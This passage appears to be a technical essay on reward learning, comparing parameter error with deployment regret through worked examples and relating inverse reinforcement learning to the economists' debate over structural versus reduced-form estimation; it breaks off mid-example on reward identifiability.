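# When accurate reward parameters and low deployment regret come apart

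## Parameter error, regret and an example where they disagree

Reward learning uses what people do or say they prefer to estimate a function that scores how good each outcome is. Engineers use such functions to train robots, route planners and language models, because for many tasks nobody knows how to write the function by hand. Economists estimate the same kind of function, which they call utility, mostly to predict how people will respond to an untried tax or regulation.

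Parameter error measures how far a learned reward's numbers are from those of the true reward, the function assumed to express what the people concerned want. Regret measures how much those people lose when a system acts on the learned reward. The two measures often agree, but a learned reward whose numbers are almost exactly right can lead to the worst choice available, and one whose numbers are wrong by a factor of four can lead to the best.

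### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition law, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. At each step, a decision maker in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state. For a car on a highway, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the actions might be steering and braking, and the transition law would cover how the traffic reacts.

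A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, and the phrase "public policy" keeps the two apart. The expected return of a policy π is the average total reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

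The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a unit of reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of a unit now. The best policy is the one with the highest J.

Much of the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) illustrates this with driving. A driver trades off features such as following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane, and can do this well without being able to state the weights. If φ is the list of features and w the list of weights, the reward is w · φ. The expected return of a policy π is then J(π) = w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the average discounted total of each feature under π. For given weights, the expected return depends on the policy only through these totals.

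### Learning a reward from choices

People do not always take the best action, or at least they do not seem to. A learner therefore needs a choice model, an assumed link from a person's reward to the choices in the data. The commonest is softmax choice, which economists call multinomial logit. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, counting both the reward now and the discounted value of what follows. The probability of a is then

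P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The number σ sets the amount of noise. As it shrinks to zero the person always takes the best action, and as it grows without limit every action becomes equally likely. Rawat and Rust show that economics and machine learning arrived at this formula with different stories behind it. In the economists' version people do choose the best action every time, but an observer cannot see everything they care about, so their choices look random from outside. In the machine learning version the formula comes from adding a bonus for randomness, or entropy, to the reward.

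Inverse reinforcement learning applies such a model to demonstrations, records of the states a person was in and the actions they took. In one standard method, the learner guesses some weights, solves for the softmax policy they imply, and compares that policy's feature totals with those in the demonstrations. If the demonstrator ran into less hazard than the policy would, the learner increases the hazard penalty and solves again. The procedure stops when the totals match, and Rawat and Rust explain that the final weights are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable.

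Comparisons are a simpler kind of data. The learner shows a person two options, x and y, and asks which is better. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the person picks x as 1/(1 + exp(−β(R(x) − R(y)))), which is softmax choice with two options and β in place of 1/σ. The learner usually collects many such answers and fits a reward whose predicted choices match them as closely as possible (Flanigan and Si, 2026, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*).

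### Two ways to score the result

Parameter error is the distance between the learned weights ŵ and the true weights w:

parameter error = ‖ŵ − w‖

Researchers differ on which distance to use. Flanigan and Si add up the absolute differences. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the error for Bradley–Terry rewards in a norm based on the covariance of the features, so errors count more in directions where the features vary more. With only one unknown weight, these refinements are unnecessary and the error is just |ŵ − w|.

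Deployment regret is the true reward lost by following the policy chosen with the learned reward. Let π̂ be the policy that looks best under the learned reward in the environment of use, and let J be the expected true return in that environment. Then

regret = max J(π) − J(π̂),

where the maximum is over all policies. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this quantity with an entropy bonus added to the return, and they report its worst value over all the transition laws in which the learned reward has to work. They report the parameter error beside it.

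A regret of 5 is hard to interpret on its own. It is a disaster if the attainable returns run from 0 to 5 and a rounding error if they run from 0 to 10,000. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, accordingly measure regret against the range of the true reward:

normalized regret = (max J(π) − J(π̂)) / (max J(π) − min J(π))

This is 0 when the system does as well as possible and 1 when it does as badly as possible.

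One problem with parameter error is that it depends on the reward's scale. Skalse and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing any of the choices it leads to. Conversely, a reward scaled down to nearly zero is very close to its negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite order. Some researchers have therefore replaced raw distance with reward distances, which ignore differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies. But the disagreement between parameter error and regret persists even when the scale is fixed and only one weight is uncertain.

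### Four options

Suppose the true reward is speed minus 2 times hazard, and two learned rewards have the correct weight on speed. Reward N, for "near", is speed minus 1.9 times hazard, so its parameter error is 0.1. Reward F, for "far", is speed minus 8 times hazard, so its error is 6. The decision takes one step, so a policy is a choice of one option, and discounting and the transition law have no effect.

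| Option | Speed | Hazard | True value | Value under N | Value under F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | −11 |
| D | 100 | 51 | −2 | 3.1 | −308 |
| E | 10 | 1 | 8 | 8.1 | 2 |

When A and B are the only options, a system using either reward correctly picks A, so regret is 0 in both cases. Observing these choices, however many times, would not show that one system has the hazard weight wrong by 6.

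We now add a third option, D, which is extremely fast and extremely hazardous. Its true value is −2, the lowest of the three. Under N it scores 100 − 96.9 = 3.1, just above A's 3, so the system with the nearly perfect reward picks the worst option. It loses 3 − (−2) = 5, the full attainable range, so its normalized regret is 1. The system using F still picks A by a wide margin.

Suppose E, which is fairly fast and slightly hazardous, replaces D. Its true value is 8, well above the other options. A system using N picks E and has zero regret. Under F, E is worth only 10 − 8 = 2, so a system using F still picks A and has a regret of 8 − 3 = 5. The attainable true values range from 1 to 8, so the normalized regret is 5/7, or about 0.71.

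| On offer | Best option | Choice under N | Regret (normalized) | Choice under F | Regret (normalized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | 0 (0) | A | 0 (0) |
| A, B, D | A | D | 5 (1) | A | 0 (0) |
| A, B, E | E | E | 0 (0) | A | 5 (5/7) |
| A, B, D, E | E | E | 0 (0) | A | 5 (1/2) |

The last row shows, a little surprisingly, that whether an error does harm can depend on an option unrelated to the error. D is as overrated under N as it was before, but the error does no harm once E is available, because D no longer ranks first.

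The rewards were the same in every row, with a parameter error of 0.1 for N and 6 for F. Given a true reward to compare with, parameter error depends only on the learned reward, whereas regret also depends on the set of options. N's regret is therefore undefined until we specify where N will be used.

Any hazard weight between about 1.94 and 7 leads to the best choice from every possible selection of these four options. A weight of 6 would work, even though its parameter error is forty times that of N. The true weight of 2 is near the lower end of this range, and N falls just below the range.

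In problems with many steps, the transition law determines which feature totals μ(π) a policy can attain, so changing it is like changing the list of options in this example. Abbeel and Ng look for a policy whose feature totals lie within ε of the expert's. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to no more than 1, the policy's true return is within ε of the expert's, whatever those weights are. They state that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many different weights can lead to policies with the same totals. The guarantee applies to the environment in which the expert's totals are the right ones to copy. For example, someone who copies the choice of A from people who had only A and B to choose from will miss E when it becomes available.

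### When a small error is expensive

An error of 0.1 in a weight of 2 sounds harmless, and with A, B and E it was. There is a short argument that shows what D adds. Let x be the truly best option and x̂ the option that comes out on top under the learned reward. Since the learned reward puts x̂ at least level with x, we have ŵ · φ(x̂) ≥ ŵ · φ(x), and rearranging gives

regret ≤ (ŵ − w) · (φ(x̂) − φ(x)).

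The regret is at most the weight error multiplied by the difference in features between the two options. When N chooses D over A, this bound is 0.1 times a hazard difference of 51, or 5.1, and the actual regret is 5. When F chooses A over E, the bound is 6 times a hazard difference of 1, or 6. F's regret is also 5, even though its weight error is 60 times N's, because the hazard difference is much smaller.

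Small weight errors therefore cause little regret when features are bounded. If every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute weight errors add up to ε, the regret of a single choice cannot exceed ε. Flanigan and Si prove a looser bound, 2ε, by counting the error once for each of the two options. They also show that the exact worst-case regret over all possible sets of options is the largest true difference in value between two options that the learned weights rank equally or in the wrong order. Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.6 and 0.4, and the learned weights are 0.5 and 0.5. An option with features (1, 0) is truly better than one with features (0, 1) by 0.2, but the learned weights rank them equally. The weight errors also add up to 0.2, so regret can reach the bound of ε.

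Such worst cases may be rare. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, with five candidates and five features per decision, artificial respondents answered difficult comparisons in ways the learning method did not account for, such as flipping a coin or favoring the candidate most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Average regret was between 0.5% and 2.6% of the typical range of values, but it reached 17% to 39% on the worst possible set of options. Whether the weights are good enough therefore depends on whether typical or worst-case decisions matter more. The averages also hold only for candidates drawn uniformly at random, which real candidates seldom are.

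Bounds of this kind also depend on feature scaling. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) gives a counterexample to taking them for granted with the feature-matching method. In it, a policy falls short of the expert by only ε on one of two features. Rescaling the features by λ₁ and λ₂ makes the policy's performance, as a share of the expert's, 1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/φ, where φ is the expert's total on the second feature. As λ₁/λ₂ grows, that share falls without limit, even though the mismatch was small in the units the algorithm used.

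Features can also become large by accumulating over time. Option D could be a policy that yields speed 1 and hazard 0.51 at every step, forever, rather than a single reckless act. With γ = 0.99, this policy has D's discounted totals of 100 and 51, because the discounted sum of a constant is that constant divided by 1 − γ. Similarly, A could be a policy with speed 0.03 and no hazard at each step. N overrates the fast policy by only 0.051 per step, but the discounted total is 5.1. More generally, because J(π) = w · μ(π), a total weight error of ε with features between 0 and 1 can cause regret of up to ε/(1 − γ), which is a hundred times ε at this discount factor.

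Normalizing cancels that multiplication because the range of attainable returns grows by the same factor, so the normalized regret of choosing D is 1 whether the stream lasts one step or forever. It stays high because D's speed and hazard nearly cancel. D has 100 units of speed and 102 units' worth of hazard, so its true value is close to those of A and B even though its features are huge. A small change in the exchange rate between speed and hazard is therefore enough to reorder the options. I expect extreme features to be much less dangerous when one of them clearly outweighs the others.

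 Where speed outweighs hazard many times over, an error of 0.1 changes the score and leaves the ranking alone.

Regret also depends on how sharply the system chooses between options. A system that always takes the top option has no regret until the hazard weight falls below 97/51, about 1.902, when D overtakes A and the regret jumps from 0 to 5. Softmax policies respond more smoothly. The analysis of Villin and colleagues implies that their regret from a small weight error u is roughly ½ uᵀHu, where the matrix H measures how sensitive the best policy is to changes in the weights under a given transition law. Halving a small error therefore cuts the regret to roughly a quarter. Because H differs between transition laws, the same u can cause high regret in one environment and none in another, for example where it affects only unreachable states. The information that Villin and colleagues' guarantee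 requires before the estimate counts as reliable grows with the square of the feature scale and the fourth power of the number of steps.

### Two questions

Which score matters depends on the use. F is good enough for a company whose vehicles choose among known routes, as long as nothing like E appears. A regulator, however, may want to know how much speed people would give up to avoid a unit of hazard. The right answer is 2. N gives 1.9 and F gives 8, and F's zero regret on A and B does not make its answer any more accurate. Flanigan and Si make the same distinction when they say that weight errors matter to anyone who reads the weights as statements of what is important to a person. Economists have also long disputed when it is worth estimating preferences at all.

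The other question is when data can recover the true parameters. Suppose people choose between A and B without noise. They always take A, which shows only that their hazard weight is above 1. The true reward, N and F all predict the same data, so they are observationally equivalent, and more choices between A and B will never separate them. Now suppose the same people follow softmax choice with σ = 1. They take B about 11.9% of the time under the true reward, 14.2% under N, and less than once in a million choices under F. A single observed choice of B almost rules out F, but distinguishing N from the true reward would take well over a thousand choices. Both results depend on knowing the amount of noise in advance, and it is rarely known.

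## The structural versus reduced-form debate in economics

Economists were debating when to estimate preferences long before researchers trained robots from demonstrations. The debate goes back to the Cowles Commission, a research group that Alfred Cowles founded to bring mathematics into economics and that was based at the University of Chicago from 1939 to 1955. Its members wanted to estimate the equations behind an economy well enough to forecast the effects of an untried tax or regulation. By the mid-1960s, according to Heckman's *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999), most economists saw the program as an intellectual success and an empirical failure. One member, Jacob Marschak, had already asked in 1953 how much of this estimation a given decision needs.

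### A monopolist and a tax

Marschak used the example of a monopolist who pays a tax on output. In a version with simple numbers, customers buy q units at a price of 10 − q, production costs nothing, and the firm pays a tax of t on each unit. Its profit is q(10 − q − t).

| Output | Profit when the tax is 2 | Profit when the tax is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |
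| 5 | 15 | −5 |

With a tax of 2, the best output is 4, which earns 16. The firm can find this out by trying different outputs and watching its profits. It can keep choosing the best output without knowing the demand curve, as long as the tax stays at 2.

Now the government raises the tax to 6, which is more than the firm has ever paid. An output of 4 now earns nothing, and the best output is 2, which earns 4. The old profits don't show this, because under the old tax an output of 2 earned less than 3, 4 or 5. A firm that keeps its old rule therefore has a regret of 4 under the new tax, though it had none under the old one.

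The firm now needs the demand curve, which it can work out from its old records if it knows what the tax does. Dividing profit by output and adding back the tax of 2 gives the price, which was 6 at an output of 4 and 8 at an output of 2. Subtracting the new tax from each price and multiplying by output gives the profits in the last column. The calculation assumes that customers care about the price and not about how much of it goes to the government. This is a small piece of economic theory that records from a single tax rate cannot test. If the tax had varied between 0 and 8 in the past, the firm could have looked up the most profitable output at a tax of 6 without using the theory.

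Rawat and Rust give Denmark's tax on new cars as a real example. The tax has long been among the highest in the world, and it has varied too little over time for anyone to estimate the effect of a large cut from past data. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore used data from the high-tax years to estimate what Danish households want from cars, then computed how the market for new and used cars would settle under other rates. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on gasoline leaves most Danes better off, increases revenue and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust compare this method to crash testing, which is a little generous because engineers can check a crash simulator against wrecked cars far more often than economists can check a model against a tax reform.

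### The Lucas critique

The monopolist's rule fails because it suited the old tax. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made the same point about whole economies. His target was the large forecasting models that economists then used to compare public policies. In simplified form, such a model predicts the next state of the economy, y′, from the current one:

y′ = F(y, x, θ, ε)

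Here y includes quantities like consumption and inflation, x includes whatever the government controls, ε is a random shock, and θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two public policies, an economist feeds in a different path for x under each policy and compares the results. This assumes that θ stays the same whichever path the government picks. But θ summarizes people's decision rules, such as how much they save when their income rises, and Lucas objected that people chose those rules to suit the old conditions. When the government changes the conditions, sensible people change their rules, which changes θ.

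Consumption is his easiest example. In Milton Friedman's theory, a household spends a fraction k of its permanent income, roughly the steady income it expects over the long run, and mostly ignores temporary ups and downs. An economist who sees only total income, and fits a straight line relating consumption to it, will get a slope of

k · Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)).

Suppose k is 0.9 and the variance of permanent income is three times that of temporary income. The slope is then 0.675, and it may forecast next quarter's consumption quite well. The government considers a tax cut of 100 per household. Households will spend about 90 of it if they expect the cut to recur every year, but very little if they expect it only once. The fitted slope predicts 67.5 in both cases. If the government regularly issues one-off rebates, and temporary income comes to vary as much as permanent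 income, the slope falls to 0.45, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Lucas concluded that success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can evaluate public policies. He also noticed that forecasters did not behave as if θ were fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and shifted the intercepts when recent errors all ran in one direction. These habits make sense if θ drifts, but then a model can have small errors one quarter ahead and unlimited uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects.

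The critique encouraged economists to build models whose parameters describe preferences and technology, in the hope that these stay the same when public policy changes. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, supports that project but admits that this may not be strictly true of any parameters. For example, if decades of heavy taxation have changed how much Danes like driving, data from those decades will not show how much they would like it under a low tax.

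### Three problems and a maxim

How much these difficulties matter depends on what the government is asking. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, distinguishes three problems:

- finding the effect of a measure that a government has already tried, in the place where it tried it;
- forecasting the effect of that measure in a different setting;
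- forecasting the effect of a measure that nobody has ever tried.

In the monopolist's town, the tax of 2 reduced output from 5 to 4, and measuring that drop is an example of the first problem. In another town, where customers pay 10 − 2q, the same tax would reduce output by only half a unit, so applying the first town's result there would overstate the drop by a factor of two. The tax of 6 is an example of the third problem.

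A randomized trial, or a historical accident that resembles one, can solve the first problem without any model of what people want. Heckman argues that only the structural approach can handle the other two. This seems a bit too strict, since Rawat and Rust accept that reduced-form methods can make some forecasts when past public policies varied enough, as when a monopolist has already faced many tax rates.

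Even when a policy has never been tried, choosing whether to adopt it may not require a complete structural model. Heckman draws from Marschak's paper what he calls Marschak's maxim, which is to solve well-posed economic problems with as few assumptions as possible. Often this means estimating a combination of parameters, which is easier to identify than the individual parameters.

Suppose the monopolist has a production cost of c per unit and faces the demand curve p = a − bq. The best output under a tax of t is

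q = (a − c − t) / 2b.

An adviser who sees outputs and profits, but not prices, can recover b and the difference a − c, which is enough to find the best output under any new per-unit tax. The adviser doesn't need to know whether a − c is large because demand is high or because production costs are low. But if the government switches to a tax that takes a share s of the price, the best output becomes (a − c/(1 − s)) / 2b. This depends on a and c separately, so the adviser can't calculate it from outputs and profits alone.

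Heckman gives an example from a study of college choice by Cameron and Taber (2004). In the model, people go to college if the earnings they expect to gain exceed the cost. An extra $1,000 of expected gain should therefore have the same effect on enrollment as a $1,000 cut in tuition. Researchers who have measured the response to tuition can forecast the response to a change in the returns to college, even if those returns have never varied. The forecast depends on people treating the two sums as equivalent. It would be wrong for students who cannot borrow, because a bill this autumn matters more to them than higher pay in ten years.

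The same maxim applies to the choice among options A, B, D and E, where a wide range of hazard weights was good enough, so estimating the weight more precisely would have been wasted effort.

### The exchange of 2010

By 2010 many economists had given up on structural models. Heckman traces this to the 1970s and 1980s, when economists used these models to estimate how taxes, wages and unions affect work and pay. The estimates changed with the modeling assumptions and were sometimes absurd. A 1986 paper by Robert LaLonde also persuaded many readers that the standard methods could not reproduce the results of a job training experiment. Even Heckman, who favors economic models, called the track record of the structural approach mixed at best in the 1999 retrospective.

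Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010) that economists had found a better approach. Rust quotes their view that improvement "has come mostly from better research designs", meaning real experiments and situations that resemble them. This is a strong argument. If a lottery decides who gets a college scholarship, winners and losers differ only by luck, so economists can compare their later earnings without relying on a theory of why people go to college. Anyone who doubts the result can check how the organizers ran the lottery.

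Interpreting the result takes more care, because some winners stay home and some losers attend anyway. Suppose 60% of winners and 40% of losers go to college, and winners later earn $1,000 a year more on average. Assume that winning affects earnings only through college, and that nobody attends only because they lost. The whole difference then comes from the 20% of people whose attendance depended on the lottery, so college raised their earnings by

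$1,000 / (0.6 − 0.4) = $5,000.

Guido Imbens and Angrist named this quantity the local average treatment effect, or LATE, in 1994.

Angus Deaton's *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010) objects that such an estimate applies to the people whose choices the lottery changed, who may not be the people of interest. It could be quite wrong for students who would go to college anyway, or who would go only with a much larger scholarship. In *Comparing IV with Structural Models* (2010), James Heckman and Sergio Urzua added that when people have more than two options, the estimate combines several comparisons. Without the scholarship, some of the 20% would have taken a job and others would have gone to vocational school. The $5,000 is an average over both groups, so it is of little use to a government considering closing the vocational schools.

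In his reply, *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010), Imbens accepted that the people whose behavior the lottery changed may not be the ideal group to study. But he argued that they are the group for whom researchers can estimate an effect without much further theory. Researchers can report that effect and extrapolate in a separate step, so that readers can see where the evidence stops. This is sound advice about reporting, but it is less useful to the official who has to decide about the vocational schools this year and will extrapolate with or without a model.

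Structural economists made a broader complaint about the scope of purely statistical models. Rust (2010), in *Comments on "Structural vs. atheoretic approaches to econometrics"*, argues that these models can rely on weaker economic theory only by leaving most of the interesting questions unanswered. They typically cannot show whether people are better off, or how people would respond to a public policy that does not yet exist.

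### Assumptions that nobody can check

Critics usually object that structural forecasts rest on too many assumptions to be credible, and that nobody can check the important ones. The monopolist example shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose an outside economist knows that production is free and sees only that the firm sells 4 units at a price of 6 under a tax of 2. If the firm is maximizing profit, the gain from selling slightly more must equal the loss from lowering the price on what it already sells. An extra unit earns 6 − 2 = 4 after tax, so the price cut needed to sell it must cost the firm about 4 across the existing 4 units. The demand curve therefore has a slope of −1 at that point. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same kind of inference.

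But many curves pass through that point with that slope. One is the straight line p = 10 − q. Another is p = 6(4/q)^(2/3), on which a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by about 1.5%. At an output of 3, the two curves give prices of 7 and 7.27, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. Yet at a tax of 6, the best output is 2 on the first curve and about 0.77 on the second.

| True demand curve | Regret from keeping output at 4 | Regret from using the other curve |
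|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4 | 1.5 |
| Constant percentage response | 9.2 | 2.2 |

The economist cannot tell from the data which curve is right, and choosing the wrong one leads to a worse result. In this example either wrong model still does better than the old habit, but that is not guaranteed in general. Reward N was almost exactly right, yet optimizing it led to the worst option once D was available, while a system that kept choosing A would have lost nothing. Charles Manski warns, in terms close to regret, that a planner who relies on untenable assumptions maximizes the welfare people would have if those assumptions held, and that people's actual welfare may be much lower.

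Michael Keane replied in *Structural vs. atheoretic approaches to econometrics* (2010) that all empirical work in economics depends heavily on prior assumptions. On this view, structural economists differ from experimentalists mainly in stating theirs. Heckman likewise complains that some economists think they have made no assumptions when they have only left them unstated. Even a randomized trial involves assumptions about behavior. If cautious people refuse to join, for example, the results describe only those who were willing to take part. Reduced-form studies without random assignment often assume that nothing unobserved affects both who receives a treatment and how they fare afterward. Rust finds this harder to believe than many of the functional forms that critics of structural models object to.

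The reply is correct about extrapolation. Anyone who expects the $5,000 to hold in another state is assuming that the people whose choices a scholarship would change there resemble those whose choices it changed here. An economist with two candidate demand curves can at least compute both answers and see how much they differ. But the reply has little force against a researcher who reports only what the lottery did to the people in it. And pointing out that the other camp is guessing too doesn't make a structural forecast more accurate.

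Rust concedes that most of the structural models economists care about are not identified without assumptions about functional form. Since every model is false in some respect, Rust proposes to judge each by whether it forecasts new data better than its rivals. That is a sensible test, but the new data should come from a period or place with a different public policy. Otherwise the test measures the kind of short-term accuracy that Lucas showed to be uninformative about the effects of a policy change. Tests under a different policy are rare, though some structural forecasts have done well when compared with field trials. In the 2014 review, Rust thought it was still unclear whether structural models had made policy forecasts much more reliable.

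### Sufficient statistics

Some economists have tried to get the benefits of a model without estimating all of it. They use theory to work out which few quantities the answer depends on, then measure those with reduced-form methods. Raj Chetty surveyed this work in 2009 under the name "sufficient statistics". Heckman treats it as a separate strand of reduced-form research, because the researchers use explicit economic models to motivate and interpret their estimates.

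A classic formula of this kind, from Arnold Harberger, gives the welfare cost of a tax. Let W be the combined welfare of buyers, sellers and the government, measured in money, and let q be the quantity sold under a tax of t per unit. In a competitive market with no other distortions,

dW/dt = t · dq/dt.

When the tax t rises slightly, buyers pay more on everything they still buy, but the government receives that money, so the two effects cancel. The welfare cost comes from the sales that no longer happen. Each of those buyers was willing to pay the production cost plus the tax, so society loses t per lost sale. An economist who knows how sales respond to the tax can therefore calculate the welfare cost without estimating anyone's utility function.

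Suppose many competing firms, also with no production costs, replace the monopolist. The price then equals the tax t, sales are 10 − t, and each extra unit of tax eliminates one sale. At a tax of 2, the formula gives a loss of 2 per unit of tax, so raising the tax to 2.1 causes a loss of about 0.2. Applying the same rate to a rise from 2 to 6 gives a loss of 8, but the true loss is 16 because the loss from each eliminated sale grows with the tax. The economist can get the right answer by adding up the formula over the whole range, but this requires assumptions about demand at taxes that nobody has observed.

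Henrik Kleven's *Sufficient Statistics Revisited* (2021) develops this into a general criticism. The simple formulas assume that reforms are small and that government policy is the only distortion in the market. Relaxing these assumptions adds so many quantities to estimate that any workable version amounts to a structural model. In the monopoly example, the monopolist's market power is a second distortion. At a tax of 2, each extra unit of tax reduces output by half a unit, so Harberger's formula gives a loss of 1 per extra unit of tax. The actual loss is 3, because buyers valued the lost half unit at a price of 6 and it would have cost nothing to produce. Measuring the response of sales more precisely would not fix this error, because it comes from the model used to derive the formula.

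### From economics to reward learning

Engineers face a similar choice when they have demonstrations of a task. They can train a system to copy what the demonstrator does in each state (imitation learning, or behavioral cloning), or they can infer a reward and derive the system's behavior from it. Rawat and Rust compare the first approach to reduced-form econometrics and the second to structural estimation. Economists call a person's observed decision rule a reduced-form model, and it is the same mathematical object as the policy learned through imitation. Structural economists and inverse reinforcement learning researchers assume that people are maximizing something, because they want to infer the preferences behind the policy. Imitation learning and reduced-form econometrics don't need that assumption.

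The comparison shows why imitation is often good enough. While the tax stayed at 2, the monopolist could keep producing 4 out of habit, and a system that copied the habit would have done just as well. The comparison also shows why people usually want to learn a reward, which lets a system plan again when conditions change. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, a policy learned by imitation failed completely. The robot was able to develop a new, crawling gait using a reward learned by a method that tries to separate what the demonstrator wants from how the environment works.

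However, inferring a reward does not guarantee this advantage. Suppose a company learns a reward for a self-driving car from city data, and the reward reflects some facts about city traffic as well as the drivers' preferences. Rawat and Rust point out that the car may drive well in the city but badly in the country, where traffic moves differently. Like the economist with the wrong demand curve, the company would then have a structural model with the weakness of a reduced-form one.

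The comparison with economics is limited because the two fields measure different things. A treatment effect is the change in some outcome when an intervention takes effect. Regret is the shortfall from the best attainable outcome. When the tax rises from 2 to 6, the profit of a monopolist who keeps producing 4 falls by 16, and the profit of one who switches to 2 falls by 12. The first has a regret of 4 and the second has a regret of 0. Someone who had measured the fall of 16 perfectly would still not know whether the firm could have done better.

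The two measures are closest when there are only two options. Let Δ be the true gain from adopting a policy, and suppose a government adopts it whenever the estimated gain is positive. Then the regret is |Δ| if the estimate has the wrong sign and 0 otherwise. If the true gain is 5, an estimate of 50 leads to no regret, whereas an estimate of −1 is much more accurate but leads to a regret of 5. A good trial is therefore often all a government needs to choose between two policies it has tried, provided the trial measures what people care about, which it may not. Heckman stresses the difference between outcomes that an outsider can observe and the participants' own valuation of a program. If a training course raises people's earnings by 3 but takes time and effort they value at 5, a trial that records earnings will show a gain of 3, although the participants are worse off by 2.

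Economists and engineers also differ in who acts on their estimates. If economists misjudge what Danes want from cars, the government may set a poor tax, but Danes will still choose their own cars. When engineers misjudge what people want, the system makes the choice for them. The system may also have options that nobody has tried. A perfect trial of A against B would show that A is better by 2, but a system that relied on it would keep choosing A after E became available, at a regret of 5.

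## What choice data can reveal about a reward

A system that may face untried options needs a reward to judge them by, and it usually infers that reward from past choices. Suppose the learner has unlimited choices from people who share one true reward and follow the softmax formula exactly, and it knows the noise level σ, the discount factor γ and the transition law. It still cannot recover the reward, because the choices leave one number undetermined in each state. Errors in these numbers do not affect decisions in the environment that produced the data, but they can lead to very bad decisions in other environments.

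### One free number per state

Under softmax choice, the probability of each action in a state has the same sum in the denominator. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

σ log( P(a | s) / P(a′ | s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Rawat and Rust point out that choice probabilities fix only the differences between the values of the options. If σ is 1 and a commuter takes the train on 90% of days and drives on 10%, the train is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more than the car. The two values could be 5 and 2.8, or −100 and −102.2.

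The next step is to get from action values to rewards. Let V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which is the value of being in state s for someone who will go on making softmax choices. The softmax formula then becomes Q(s, a) = V(s) + σ log P(a | s). The action value is also the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, so

r(s, a) = σ log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a].

The data supply everything on the right-hand side except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function. For each V, exactly one reward has that value function and produces the observed behavior. Most of the proof is a short check that V satisfies its own definition under the reward above. It does because Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ) equals exp(V(s)/σ) times the sum of the choice probabilities, and those probabilities sum to 1. The rest of the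 proof shows that no other value function satisfies the definition for the same reward.

Choice data also can't determine every reward because there are more unknowns than independent measurements. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the data contain only 20 independent numbers. More observations would measure those 20 numbers more precisely but wouldn't add new ones.

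The easiest choice is to set V to zero everywhere, which leaves

r(s, a) = σ log P(a | s).

This estimate, the logarithm of the choice probability, fits any behavior perfectly, because putting it into the softmax formula returns the same probabilities. The commuter gets a reward of −0.1 for the train and −2.3 for the car. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this estimate as a stand-in for the true reward, which is legitimate for some purposes. But it can be an absurd description of what people want. A student who studies every evening to pass an exam gets a high reward for studying, and passing the exam adds nothing. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the demonstrator ignores the future in this way.

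The full set of observationally equivalent rewards is

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′) | s, a] − h(s),

where h is any function of the state. Economists and computer scientists reached this result by different routes. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that choice probabilities determine differences in action values. Rust showed in 1994 that the reward itself is not identified without further restrictions, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar analyzed in 2002 what choice probabilities do reveal once the discount factor is known. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell were interested in training. In 1999 they asked which bonuses an engineer can add to a reward without changing the best policy, and their answer was potential shaping, the discounted change in some function of the state.

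Shaping doesn't change how policies rank in the original environment because the added terms cancel. The first step adds γh(s₁) − h(s₀), the next adds γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁), and so on, until only −h(s₀) is left. No action can affect the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. A suitable h can therefore make the parameter error arbitrarily large without causing any regret, as long as the environment stays the same.

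### Swapping two destinations

A small example shows what happens when something does change. The discount factor is 0.9. From the start, action L leads to place x and action R leads to place y, and then the problem ends. The "place reward" gives 10 for reaching x and 0 for everything else. The "action reward" gives 9 for choosing L and 0 for everything else, including reaching x.

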